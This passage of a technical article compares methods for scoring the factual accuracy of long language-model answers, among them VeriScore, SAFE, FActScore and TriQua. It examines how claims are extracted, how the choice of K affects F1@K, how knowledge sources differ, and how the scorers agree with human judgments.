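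| Pool that set K | K | F1@K before training | F1@K after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, including five that give very short answers | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

Both scores change by more than 0.1, even though the responses and the verdicts on their claims are the same. This change is several times larger than the biggest gap between the two columns, which is 0.032. Comparing F1@K scores from papers that used different pools can therefore be badly misleading.

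The ranking was much more stable. All six models kept the same order on biographies at every value of K. Five of them wrote answers of roughly similar length, so changing K affected their scores in much the same way. Responses A and B show that the ranking can change with K when lengths differ widely.

A small change in K can affect a conclusion. Adding one more training run to the pool raised K for biographies from 20 to 23, which lowered every score by 0.01 to 0.02. As a result, the only significant improvement from a training method, apart from one produced by extremely short answers, was no longer significant. Amatya and colleagues kept K at 20 so that one run would not change all the other results. This rule is sensible, and they report its effect openly, but an improvement that disappears when K moves from 20 to 23 is weak evidence that the training worked.

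### Reporting the number of supported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) avoid K by reporting precision alongside the average number of supported claims per response. They consider the median a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't show how many claims a complete answer would contain. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the formula Song and colleagues published caps it at 1.

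Reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately makes trade-offs between them visible. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with similar models that don't. Across six sets of prompts, QwQ 32B had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B (38.3% compared with 51.4%) but gave more supported claims (27.3 compared with 21.9), a trade-off that some users might accept. DeepSeek R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3 on both measures.

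The drawback is that precision and the number of supported claims don't produce a ranking when one model does better on the first and another does better on the second. Someone still has to decide how much precision to give up for more detail, and in F1@K the choice of K sets that trade-off. The number of supported claims also has no upper limit, so a developer trying to maximize it would have a reason to keep making answers longer.

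Neither the count nor F1@K shows whether an answer includes the most important facts, because any K supported claims earn full recall. *VeriFact* (2025) instead measures recall against a list of reference facts for each prompt. For questions from Reddit, it takes the facts from several highly rated human answers and keeps those it can confirm. This is closer to the usual meaning of recall, but someone has to prepare a list for every prompt, and a correct fact that none of the human answers mentioned earns no credit for recall.

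## How does VeriScore work?

VeriScore takes its final formula, F1@K, from SAFE but changes most of the steps before it. Song and colleagues narrowed what the scorer extracts, dropped SAFE's revision and relevance steps, and simplified the search. They first built the scorer by prompting GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then trained small open models to imitate them.

### Events and states

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity a reader needs to know which one it is. Both terms come from linguistics. An event is a change of state, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." A state is a condition that holds, such as "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA."

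Under VeriScore's definition, the NVIDIA sentence is a single claim with three parts (the founding, the year and the place), and the evidence has to support all three. If a model wrongly gave the year as 1995, VeriScore would mark the whole claim unsupported, while FActScore could still credit separate facts about the founding and the place.

The extraction prompt tells the model to skip stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions, and includes worked examples. In one, a writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett on lost youth and speculates that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The model should extract only the fact that Garnett said those words. In another, the text is a personal story about a quarrel over wedding cake samples, and the correct output is "No verifiable claim."

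To test whether the extractor skips such material, Song and colleagues counted the claims it found in GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompts. It found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of nonfiction books, 0.92 in answers to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 0.03 in short stories. These differences are as expected, but a low count doesn't show that the claims extracted from fiction are checkable. The researchers also read the claims extracted from two models' stories and judged that 83% of one model's and 71% of the other's could be confirmed or refuted, so the extractor does pick up some uncheckable claims from fiction.

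Song and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a verifiable claim is "a working definition rather than a formal one." Their example of a hard case is a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's karate victory solidified his reputation, which could describe a single state, or one event and two states. If the search results confirm the victory and the reputation but not the link between them, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 when treated as one claim and 2 out of 3 when split into three.

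VeriScore's definition of a claim is clearer about what to leave out than about where one claim ends and the next begins. The prompt leaves that boundary unclear because it calls for both complete events or states and as many "fine-grained facts" as possible. One of its examples splits a single sentence about sweet potato roots into five claims: that they are large, starchy, sweet-tasting and tuberous, and that people use them as a vegetable.

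Even the first of these is imperfect in practice. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators examine 300 claims that VeriScore had extracted, and both judged that 24 were not claims. The paper also describes a biography of the musician Mindy Smith from which VeriScore extracted bare song titles and labeled them supported.

### The sliding window

VeriScore extracts claims from a text one sentence at a time. Each prompt marks the sentence and includes up to three sentences before it and one after it. The model extracts claims only from the marked sentence, but it can use the others to replace pronouns and fill in names, dates and places.

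If the text answers a question, VeriScore puts the question in front of the window, because answers often don't repeat the names in the question. For other texts, it puts the paragraph's first sentence there if the paragraph has more than five sentences.

The window replaces SAFE's revision step. If a biography mentioned *The Devil's Advocate* in one sentence and named the director of "the film" in the next, VeriScore's extractor would receive both sentences together and could use the title in the claim from the start. For a sentence with four claims, SAFE makes one model call for extraction, four for revision and four for relevance, while VeriScore makes one in total.

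The drawback is that the extractor isn't given a name that last appeared five sentences earlier, unless the name is also in the question or the opening sentence. Some extracted claims lack the detail needed to identify their subject, such as "Martha had passed away" in the paper's data. A search can't establish whether this is true, so VeriScore marks it unsupported. The error counts against the model that wrote the text, even if the text made clear who Martha was.

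### Searching with the claim itself

VeriScore searches Google once for each claim, through a service called Serper, using the claim itself as the query. SAFE instead has a model write several queries for each claim. VeriScore keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link, but doesn't open the pages. It includes the link because the verification prompt tells the model to consider whether the source is trustworthy.

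Song and colleagues asked annotators whether each search result supported or contradicted the claim. The first result did one or the other 35.6% of the time, the sixth to ninth 27% to 29% of the time, and the tenth only 13.3% of the time. Even the first result usually did neither, which is a good reason to read more than one or two.

Because VeriScore relies on snippets, it can miss evidence on the pages it finds. For one claim about Google Angular, a tool for building web applications, the snippets didn't connect Angular with Google, but a notice at the bottom of one of the pages did. Differences in wording can also cause errors. A claim about placing extra locomotives along a long train was marked unsupported because the snippet that made the same point called them "DPUs".

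### Four outcomes and two labels

The verifier combines up to ten search results into one verdict. Song and colleagues define four outcomes by looking at each part of the claim separately. For each part p, sup(p) means that at least one search result supports it, and con(p) means that at least one contradicts it.

| Outcome | In words | In logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Every part has support, and nothing contradicts any part. | for every p: sup(p) and not con(p) |
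| Contradicted | Some part has evidence against it and none for it. | for some p: con(p) and not sup(p) |
| Inconclusive (a) | Some part has no evidence either way. | for some p: not sup(p) and not con(p) |
| Inconclusive (b) | Some part has evidence both for and against it. | for some p: sup(p) and con(p) |

Suppose the search results for the NVIDIA claim confirm that Huang founded the company in California. If they also give 1993 as the founding year, the claim is supported. If they give only a different year, it is contradicted. If they give no year, it is inconclusive (a), and if some give 1993 and others 1995, it is inconclusive (b).

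The last three outcomes can overlap. If the results give a different year from the claim and omit the place, the claim meets the conditions for both "contradicted" and "inconclusive (a)", and the definitions include no rule for choosing between them. Every claim that isn't supported meets at least one of the three, so merging them into a single "unsupported" label removes the ambiguity.

Song and colleagues merged the "contradicted" and "inconclusive" labels because contradictions were so rare. They also write that language models did worse when choosing among three labels (supported, contradicted and inconclusive) instead of two, which was true of three of the four models they tested. GPT-4o did better with three, so they let it use all three when it labeled training data and merged the two labels afterwards.

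Contradiction can also be hard to recognize. One worked example in the verification prompt labels the claim that Vikings transported livestock in their longships as contradicted. The only search result printed with it is a Quora answer saying that Vikings carried horses in boats very similar to longships but with flat flooring. That is weak evidence against the claim, and the example follows an instruction to consider how trustworthy each source is. The full example includes other results that may have made the case stronger.

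### The study of 320 claims

To find out how often each outcome occurs, Song and colleagues gave three annotators 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from model responses, along with the search results for each. All three judged the same 50 claims, and each judged another 90 alone.

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive (a): no evidence on some part | 128 | 40% |
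| Inconclusive (b): conflicting evidence | 7 | 2.2% |

All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 shared claims, and two agreed on another 14%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. People can therefore do the task fairly consistently. Some disagreements were simple mistakes, such as confusing two writers with similar names. Others concerned how strictly to read a claim. For example, one annotator rejected a claim that parents "can" choose a child's traits because the sources said only that they "could". The two claims on which all three differed counted as inconclusive by default.

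The search results clearly contradicted only 9, or about 6%, of the 144 claims that VeriScore would count as unsupported. They were inconclusive for the rest, so a factual precision of 55% doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false. Even if every supported claim is true and every contradicted one false, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on how many of the inconclusive ones are true.

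More searching doesn't easily narrow that range. Song and colleagues picked 15 inconclusive claims at random and investigated them by hand, reading full web pages and running further searches. They confirmed one, the Angular claim, and found weak evidence against another, about the chemistry of a discharging battery. The other 13 remained unresolved, two of them because they were too vague to check. One of these two describes archaeologists finding Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon", without giving a year or a name. The sample is small, but it suggests that evidence is often missing because of the claim itself, not just because the search was too limited.

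The label can also be wrong when the search results contain the necessary evidence. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the annotators saw up to ten search results for each claim. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, though they didn't see VeriScore's labels. Both studies give reasons to trust a "supported" label more than an "unsupported" one, and to treat VeriScore's precision as a low estimate of how much of a text is true.

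### The open-weight models

Running VeriScore on GPT-4 and GPT-4o was expensive, so Song and colleagues trained two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to replace them. One extracts claims and the other verifies them.

For extraction, Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, was trained on about 99,600 examples of GPT-4's output. In roughly a third of them, the correct answer was that the sentence contained no verifiable claim. The trained model sees the whole response with one sentence marked, so it can look further back for a name than GPT-4 could. However, it learned from claims that GPT-4 had extracted while seeing only a window of the text.

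Mistral's output was identical to GPT-4's for 43.7% of 300 test sentences. Many of the other outputs differed only in word order. Two authors compared the 169 pairs that weren't identical and found GPT-4 slightly better overall, although they often disagreed about which output was better.

Some of the differences would affect a score. Mistral occasionally dropped an important word, such as "summarily" from a claim about "summarily laying off workers". It also sometimes extracted one claim where GPT-4 had extracted two, which changes the number of claims, or extracted claims from text after the marked sentence.

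GPT-4o created the verifier's training data by labeling 13,403 claims based on their search results. About three quarters of the labels were "supported", so the researchers included each unsupported example three times to keep the model from learning to label too many claims as supported. The best verifier was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

Song and colleagues report that this small verifier reached an F1 of 0.841 on the 320 human-labeled claims. But the table they cite lists only the four large models they prompted, and it gives 0.841 as GPT-4o's score. The verifier may have scored exactly the same as GPT-4o, its teacher, or the text may give GPT-4o's score by mistake.

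The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the "overall" F1 in every row of the table is identical to the F1 for supported claims. A verifier that accepted all 320 claims would score 0.71 on that measure. On unsupported claims, which are the ones that matter for finding errors, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.731 and Claude 3 Opus's was slightly higher, at 0.758.

### How researchers use VeriScore now

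VeriScore is still in regular use, though often with newer backbone models. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract and judge the claims for VeriScore. They scored much smaller open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to train models to leave unreliable parts of their reasoning out of their final answers. Their main method raised the average VeriScore of Llama 3.1 8B across five sets of prompts from 61.5 to 71.8.

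VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores. The labels were used to train the models to recognize which steps of their reasoning were reliable, based on the share of each step's claims that search results supported. Any systematic error in VeriScore could therefore affect both the training and the test. The 2024 comparison with human labels doesn't help to estimate that error, because it didn't include GPT-5.

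Researchers also apply VeriScore to texts other than chatbot answers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used it and three other scorers to compare human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored higher on average with all four scorers, by 0.04 to 0.13.

The original VeriScore paper has an error in one formula, which anyone reimplementing the scorer from it needs to correct. The printed definition of S, the number of supported claims, divides by the number of extracted claims, and the precision formula then divides by that number again. As printed, the formulas would give a response with 20 claims, all supported, a precision of 0.05 instead of 1. Luo and colleagues define S as a plain count, which is clearly the intended definition.

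In the VeriScore paper, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of extracted claims, but Luo and colleagues describe it as the median number of supported claims. For the same responses, Luo and colleagues' K can't be higher and will usually be lower, which makes full recall easier to reach.

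## Which method extracts better claims?

Suppose a user asks a model who Elin Marsh was, the imaginary botanist from the first section, and the model answers: "Elin Marsh was born in Cardiff in 1904. She joined the herbarium at Leeds in 1931. Her drawings are the loveliest in Welsh botany. The herbarium closed in 1938 because Marsh resigned." The four sentences contain a plain fact, a pronoun, an opinion and a statement about a cause.

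The table shows the result of applying each method's rules by hand. The actual programs might split the sentences differently.

| Sentence | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Elin Marsh was born in Cardiff. Elin Marsh was born in 1904. | Elin Marsh was born in Cardiff. Elin Marsh was born in 1904. | Elin Marsh was born in Cardiff in 1904. |
| Pronoun | She joined the herbarium at Leeds. She joined the herbarium in 1931. | Elin Marsh joined the herbarium at Leeds. Elin Marsh joined the herbarium at Leeds in 1931. | Elin Marsh joined the herbarium at Leeds in 1931. |
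| Opinion | Her drawings are the loveliest in Welsh botany. | Elin Marsh's drawings are the loveliest in Welsh botany. | No claim |
| Cause | The herbarium closed in 1938. Marsh resigned. | The herbarium at Leeds closed in 1938. Elin Marsh resigned from the herbarium at Leeds. | The herbarium at Leeds closed in 1938 because Elin Marsh resigned. |
| Number of claims | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Now suppose that Marsh did resign, but that the herbarium closed because it ran out of money. The knowledge source confirms everything in the passage except the opinion and the cause. FActScore and SAFE would each find support for six of their seven claims, or 86%. The claim they mark unsupported would be the opinion, and the false cause would go unnoticed. (SAFE's relevance check might also drop the claim about the closure, which would lower its score to 83%.)

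VeriScore would find support for two of its three claims, a precision of 67%, and would detect the false cause. But its definition of a verifiable claim leaves unclear whether the last sentence describes one event or two. If the extractor split that sentence, VeriScore would have four claims, all supported, and a precision of 100%.

### What a good list of claims needs

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) judges a list of claims by whether they follow from the text, cover all of it and are as small as possible. Its example is a sentence that calls the computer pioneer Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A list containing only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" leaves out most of the sentence. A claim that he was a dancer doesn't follow from the sentence. "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" is too large,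 because a checker can't accept one half and reject the other.

Later researchers add that a claim should make sense alone and that claims shouldn't overlap. Together these give four requirements:

- Every claim is faithful to the text.
- The list is complete, which means it covers everything checkable, including causes and conditions.
- Each claim is self-contained. "She joined the herbarium in 1931" is not.
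- The claims are neither so coarse that they hide which part is wrong nor so fine that they repeat each other or lose their point.

These requirements conflict. Making a claim self-contained usually makes it longer, and making it smaller usually removes context.

No study has compared FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore on all four criteria. The available evidence favors VeriScore, mainly because its claims overlap less and it leaves out most opinions. There is much less evidence on whether its claims keep causes and conditions from the original text.

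### The VeriScore preference study

Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources: Wikipedia, other web pages, biographies, ChatGPT conversations, history answers, simple explanations, personal anecdotes and short stories. GPT-4 extracted the claims for half of the texts and Claude 3 for the other half. Three freelance annotators saw each text with both lists of claims, in random order.

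The three annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims over VeriScore's in 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those were close calls. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. They also clearly favored VeriScore on biographies, the kind of text for which Min and colleagues wrote the prompt that SAFE uses.

The annotators' comments help explain the result. SAFE's lists of claims included subjective statements ("I am 1000% better"), personal experience ("My grandpa assembled a TV"), trivia ("3.2 is a number"), and statements too vague to check ("All My Sons has key themes"). SAFE also split praise for Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

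The comparison has two problems. The first is that Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, so the annotators didn't see SAFE's final lists. Judging by their separate test of that check, the full SAFE would have avoided some of the faults the annotators noticed, but it would also have lost some relevant claims. The check removes about one claim in nine, so including it is unlikely to have reversed the result of 334 to 26.

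The second, more serious problem is that Song and colleagues asked the annotators to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what they had designed VeriScore to produce. Their picture of the annotation screen shows a student's story about a geometry test. One list contains seven claims, including "I've never been great at math", and the other reads "No verifiable claims." Anyone following the instructions would have to choose the second list. The anecdotes and short stories consist largely of unverifiable content like this, so VeriScore had a built-in advantage on two of the eight sources.

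The study is good evidence that VeriScore's extractor works as its designers intended, but weaker evidence that the extracted claims are complete. It didn't test whether those claims lead to more accurate scores. The result for biographies is more persuasive than the overall figure because biographies contain little fiction or personal experience for the extractor to leave out.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared four claim-extraction methods, including FActScore's and VeriScore's prompts, on 25 model responses. Three of the researchers rated the claims for five qualities without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's lists were about as complete as VeriScore's, but they scored close to zero on uniqueness because so many claims overlapped. They also included trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025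 is a date". The comparison included the researchers' own method, but they had no obvious reason to favor VeriScore over FActScore.

### How much the extraction prompt changes a score

FActScore counts every unsupported claim against the model that wrote the text, even if the extraction step introduced the error. To see how much extraction matters, Wanner and colleagues took 500 biographies from each of 12 models and varied only the extraction method.

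They also proposed DecompScore, the average number of extracted claims per biography that the original sentences support. A language model checks each claim against the sentence it came from rather than against Wikipedia, so DecompScore measures extraction, not the biography's accuracy.

| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Claims that the sentence supports | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
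| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| Grammar rules, with a model tidying the wording | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with new examples based on Russell | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |

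The same biographies score from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method used to extract claims. Most of that range comes from the grammar-based method, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other five methods differ by 2.3 points on average.

The effect on a single model can be larger. GPT-4 scores 55.9% with FActScore's prompt and 51.1% with the last prompt in the table. The choice of prompt can also change which of two models scores higher. The open model Alpaca 65B beats InstructGPT with FActScore's prompt, 46.9% to 43.6%, but falls slightly behind with the WiCE prompt, 42.8% to 43.2%.

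The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Rewording the instruction had almost no effect. For the last prompt, Wanner and colleagues re-split FActScore's example sentences by hand, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that a basic fact states a property of one thing or a relation between two. This raised the number of claims by a third.

They argue that the method with the highest DecompScore gives the most trustworthy FActScore. This overstates what DecompScore shows, because it rewards every additional claim that follows from the sentence, even one that repeats another, so all four claims about Longwood House would count. VeriScore, which wasn't in the test, would probably score low because it keeps details together and leaves out opinions on purpose.

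A more useful result is the percentage of extracted claims that the original sentence supports, which is between 94% and 98% for all five methods that prompt a model to split the sentence. Language models rarely invent claims when splitting a biography, so their more important errors are probably omissions.

### Claims that lose a cause or a condition

One answer in *VeriFact* says that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted this claim without the condition. Searching for evidence of a general fall in the gold price would then test a claim that the answer didn't make.

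Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition, and 38% were unclear about who or what they referred to. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per response and missed 1.24 temporal or causal links.

A second test included FActScore and the repair method that the paper proposes, also called VeriFact. VeriScore was not part of it.

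| Method | Incomplete claims | Missing links per response | Share of human-written claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

The first and third columns are percentages, and the second is a count. FActScore missed fewer than one link per response, which the paper attributes to its coarser claims, since they leave fewer gaps in the text.

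The researchers chose responses in which SAFE's claims had many such problems, so none of these figures is a typical error rate. GPT-4o counted the problems, although its agreement with the human annotators in the earlier study was weak (a kappa of 0.34). The choice of responses and the use of GPT-4o probably account for much of the jump in SAFE's rate from 12.7% to 56.7%.

SAFE's lead over FActScore on incomplete claims is more convincing, because choosing texts on which SAFE did badly should have put it at a disadvantage. SAFE probably leads because its revision step replaces pronouns. Pronouns may also explain part of FActScore's low coverage, since a claim about "it" is hard to match with a human-written claim that names the subject.

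VeriFact's lead is less certain. It uses GPT-4o as one of three models to find incomplete claims to repair, and the test then used GPT-4o with the same prompt to count the incomplete claims that remained. However, a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still left only 26.3% of claims incomplete.

Lost context also affects scores. After the annotators repaired the incomplete claims, 24.9% of them received a different verdict. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

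Dropping the false cause from the sentence about the herbarium makes an inaccurate answer look right, because the two remaining claims are both supported. Dropping a condition can make an accurate answer look wrong. "The path floods if the river rises" may be true, but if the river hasn't risen for years, a scorer will find no support for "The path floods".

When VeriFact detects that splitting a sentence has lost a link between its parts, it adds a separate claim that states the link. This works for the herbarium example, but some sentences have no useful smaller parts. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be for serious misconduct, not political disagreements. A checker who confirmed that the House impeached Johnson would learn almost nothing about the precedent.

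### Adding context without changing the claim

Restoring context to a claim can also change whether it is true. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of an answer that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the answer gives "He was a director", which is true but doesn't name him. Adding context gives "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false.

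With the prompt based on Russell, expanding the claims after splitting raised the average FActScore on FActScore's biographies from 33.0% to 46.0%, although the biographies and the number of claims stayed the same. This increase is much larger than the differences between extraction prompts.

In a closer comparison, expanding small claims changed the verdict from unsupported to supported for about 16% of them and from supported to unsupported for about 3%. In nearly half of the first group, the expanded version had replaced a pronoun. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim with "Susan Sarandon" in place of "She".

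These results suggest that pronouns can cause errors even when FActScore checks each claim against one person's article, at least with the small LLaMA model that Wanner and colleagues used as the verifier.

The added context may be wrong. "He began his wrestling career" was true of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the expanded claim also gave him another wrestler's name, and the verifier rejected it. DnDScore, the paper's proposed method, accepted the wrestling claim because it shows the verifier both versions and asks it to judge only the shorter one, using the longer one as context.

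DnDScore's way of separating the claim from its context is sensible, but the average scores don't show that it is more accurate. It gave the same biographies average scores between 41.5% and 61.5%, depending on how the researchers produced the claims and the context. Without human verdicts on the same claims, we can't tell which score is closest to the truth.

Claimify, which Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson introduced in 2025, divides the work differently. According to Magomere and colleagues, it first selects what to check, then resolves ambiguities, then extracts claims. They add that pipelines with several stages cost more and take longer. Metropolitansky and Larson also proposed testing whether claims follow from the text, make sense on their own and cover the text. These tests resemble three of the four requirements above, but they don't show how Claimify compares with VeriScore.

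*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context attached to the claim but scores it separately. In the paper's example, the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes a core claim about the population with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. If only the year were wrong, VeriScore would give the sentence 0 out of 1, while TriQua would give it 2 out of 3. In the herbarium example, a false cause would count as one error, and the closure and its date would still get credit.

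On 157 ChatGPT biographies that humans had checked for FActScore, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 points and VeriScore's by 9.0 when both used the largest Qwen model as their backbone. TriQua was also closer with the other four backbones. But when Liu and colleagues scored each TriQua claim as a whole, including its qualifiers, TriQua was further from the human scores than VeriScore with all five backbones. TriQua's improvement therefore came from how it counts, not from extracting better claims. The human scores are based on counts of small atomic facts, which favors a scorer that counts small parts.

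A direct test of the claims had mixed results. On answers to LongFact prompts, a Qwen model judged that 98.5% of TriQua's claims followed from the text, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's. But it judged 95.4% of TriQua's claims self-contained, compared with 98.0% of VeriScore's. Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore sometimes adds details that the text doesn't contain. Its method seems to make claims easier to understand alone but slightly less likely to be faithful to the text.

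### When is it better not to split?

Splitting short claims may not help at all. Liu and colleagues tested this on fact-checking datasets that supply evidence with each claim. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well each method separated supported claims from unsupported ones.

| Method | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
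| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |

Splitting gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. In this test, TriQua rejects the whole claim if any part is rejected, and the researchers found that it was often too strict. But the test also favors not splitting, because the claims are short and the verifier doesn't have to search for evidence.

Magomere and colleagues also found that very fine splitting was a disadvantage. They compared extraction methods on six sets of texts, taking some of the figures from earlier work with a similar setup. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and an F1 of 65.5, while VeriScore's produced an average of 8.3 claims and an F1 of 69.8.

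Part of that gap comes from how the test combined the verdicts. In four of the six sets, it counted a text as supported only if every claim extracted from it was supported. FActScore's prompt extracted about 10.8 claims per sentence from PerplexityAI's biographies, while VeriScore's extracted about 2.5. If a verifier correctly accepted 95% of supported claims, and its errors were independent, a fully supported sentence would pass about 57% of the time with FActScore's claims and 88% with VeriScore's. FActScore normally reports the percentage of supported claims, so a single wrong verdict affects the score less.

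Splitting too little also causes errors on long answers. DyDecomp, a method that learns when to split, produced only about 1.7 claims per text. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues explain that an unsupported answer usually mixes supported and unsupported claims. A search based on a long passage is less likely to find evidence against the one part that is wrong.

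*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences. It studied a related task, finding likely errors by testing whether a model repeats the same information when it answers a prompt several times. This method uses no outside evidence, so the result may not carry over fully to fact-checking, but isolating a doubtful detail should help with both.

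## How much depends on checking against Wikipedia or the web?

A scorer can mark a claim as supported only if its knowledge source contains the evidence. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the film's Wikipedia article supports the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the article on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not. A scorer that checks only the actor's article would therefore count the claim as an error, while one that searches all of Wikipedia would count it as supported.

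Scorers mainly use four knowledge sources. FActScore's program, SAFE and VeriScore use two of them between them. Huang and Chen search all of Wikipedia, and *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) downloads the full web pages behind the search results.

| Knowledge source | Used by | Where evidence about Hackford could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's own article | FActScore's automatic version | Nowhere, because Flaherty's article doesn't name the director |
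| All of Wikipedia | Huang and Chen | The film's article |
| Search snippets | SAFE, VeriScore | A search result whose few visible lines name the director |
| Full web pages | FaStfact | Any page in the results that names the director, even far down |

### One article instead of the web

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues measured how much the source can matter. They used VeriScore to check biographies written by a small Llama model and by versions of it trained to be more factual, then used the same verifier to check the same claims against each person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia.

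For the untrained model, average precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0% when claims were checked against the article passages instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for all the versions that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and web search also supported nearly all the claims that the passages did.

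The averages in the study allow a rough breakdown of the untrained model's claims. The figures are claims per biography.

| | Web supports | Web doesn't support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article supports | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Article doesn't support | 7.0 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Total | 12.0 | 15.6 | 27.6 |

When claims are checked against the Wikipedia article instead of the web, about seven per biography change from supported to unsupported. Adding the article to web search would gain only about half a supported claim per biography. Zhao and colleagues' scorer tries Wikipedia first and then the web, which on these biographies would probably give almost the same precision as the web alone.

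The change of source also affected how the models ranked on precision. With web search, the versions trained with the FLAME and FactGRPO methods scored slightly below the untrained model. With the article, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

Some of the lost claims were irrelevant and shouldn't have counted as supported. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, one model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. A web search can confirm facts about the soprano, but an article about Rangi is unlikely to contain them, so checking only that article is a crude test of relevance. Still, irrelevant claims can't explain most of the drop. Removing them lowered the untrained model's web-supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6 per biography, so they account for at most 1.4 of the seven lost claims.

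A more serious complication is that the retrieval method changed along with the source. Amatya and colleagues split each article into 25-word windows and ranked them with BM25, a formula that favors passages sharing words with the query. FActScore uses passages of up to 256 tokens. A 25-word window can separate an event from its date, and BM25 can miss evidence worded differently from the query. Some of the drop may therefore come from poor searching rather than gaps in the article.

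The study's human audit also found more mistakes among the claims the verifier accepted from the article than among those it accepted from web search. Where the two annotators agreed about the article passages, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. For web search, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts. The annotators read at most ten passages from each article, so the audit couldn't detect evidence elsewhere in the article that the search had missed.

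### Replacing Google with all of Wikipedia

Huang and Chen made a different substitution and found very little effect. They wanted to run SAFE's evaluation on LongFact prompts but couldn't afford to search Google for every claim, so they searched a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, divided into 33 million passages. Their retriever, ColBERT-v2, compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, so it depends less on exact word matches than BM25 does. It fetched three passages per query, with at most two queries per claim.

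Preliminary experiments compared how many claims each version marked as supported and unsupported. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, so the versions tended to give high and low counts to the same responses.

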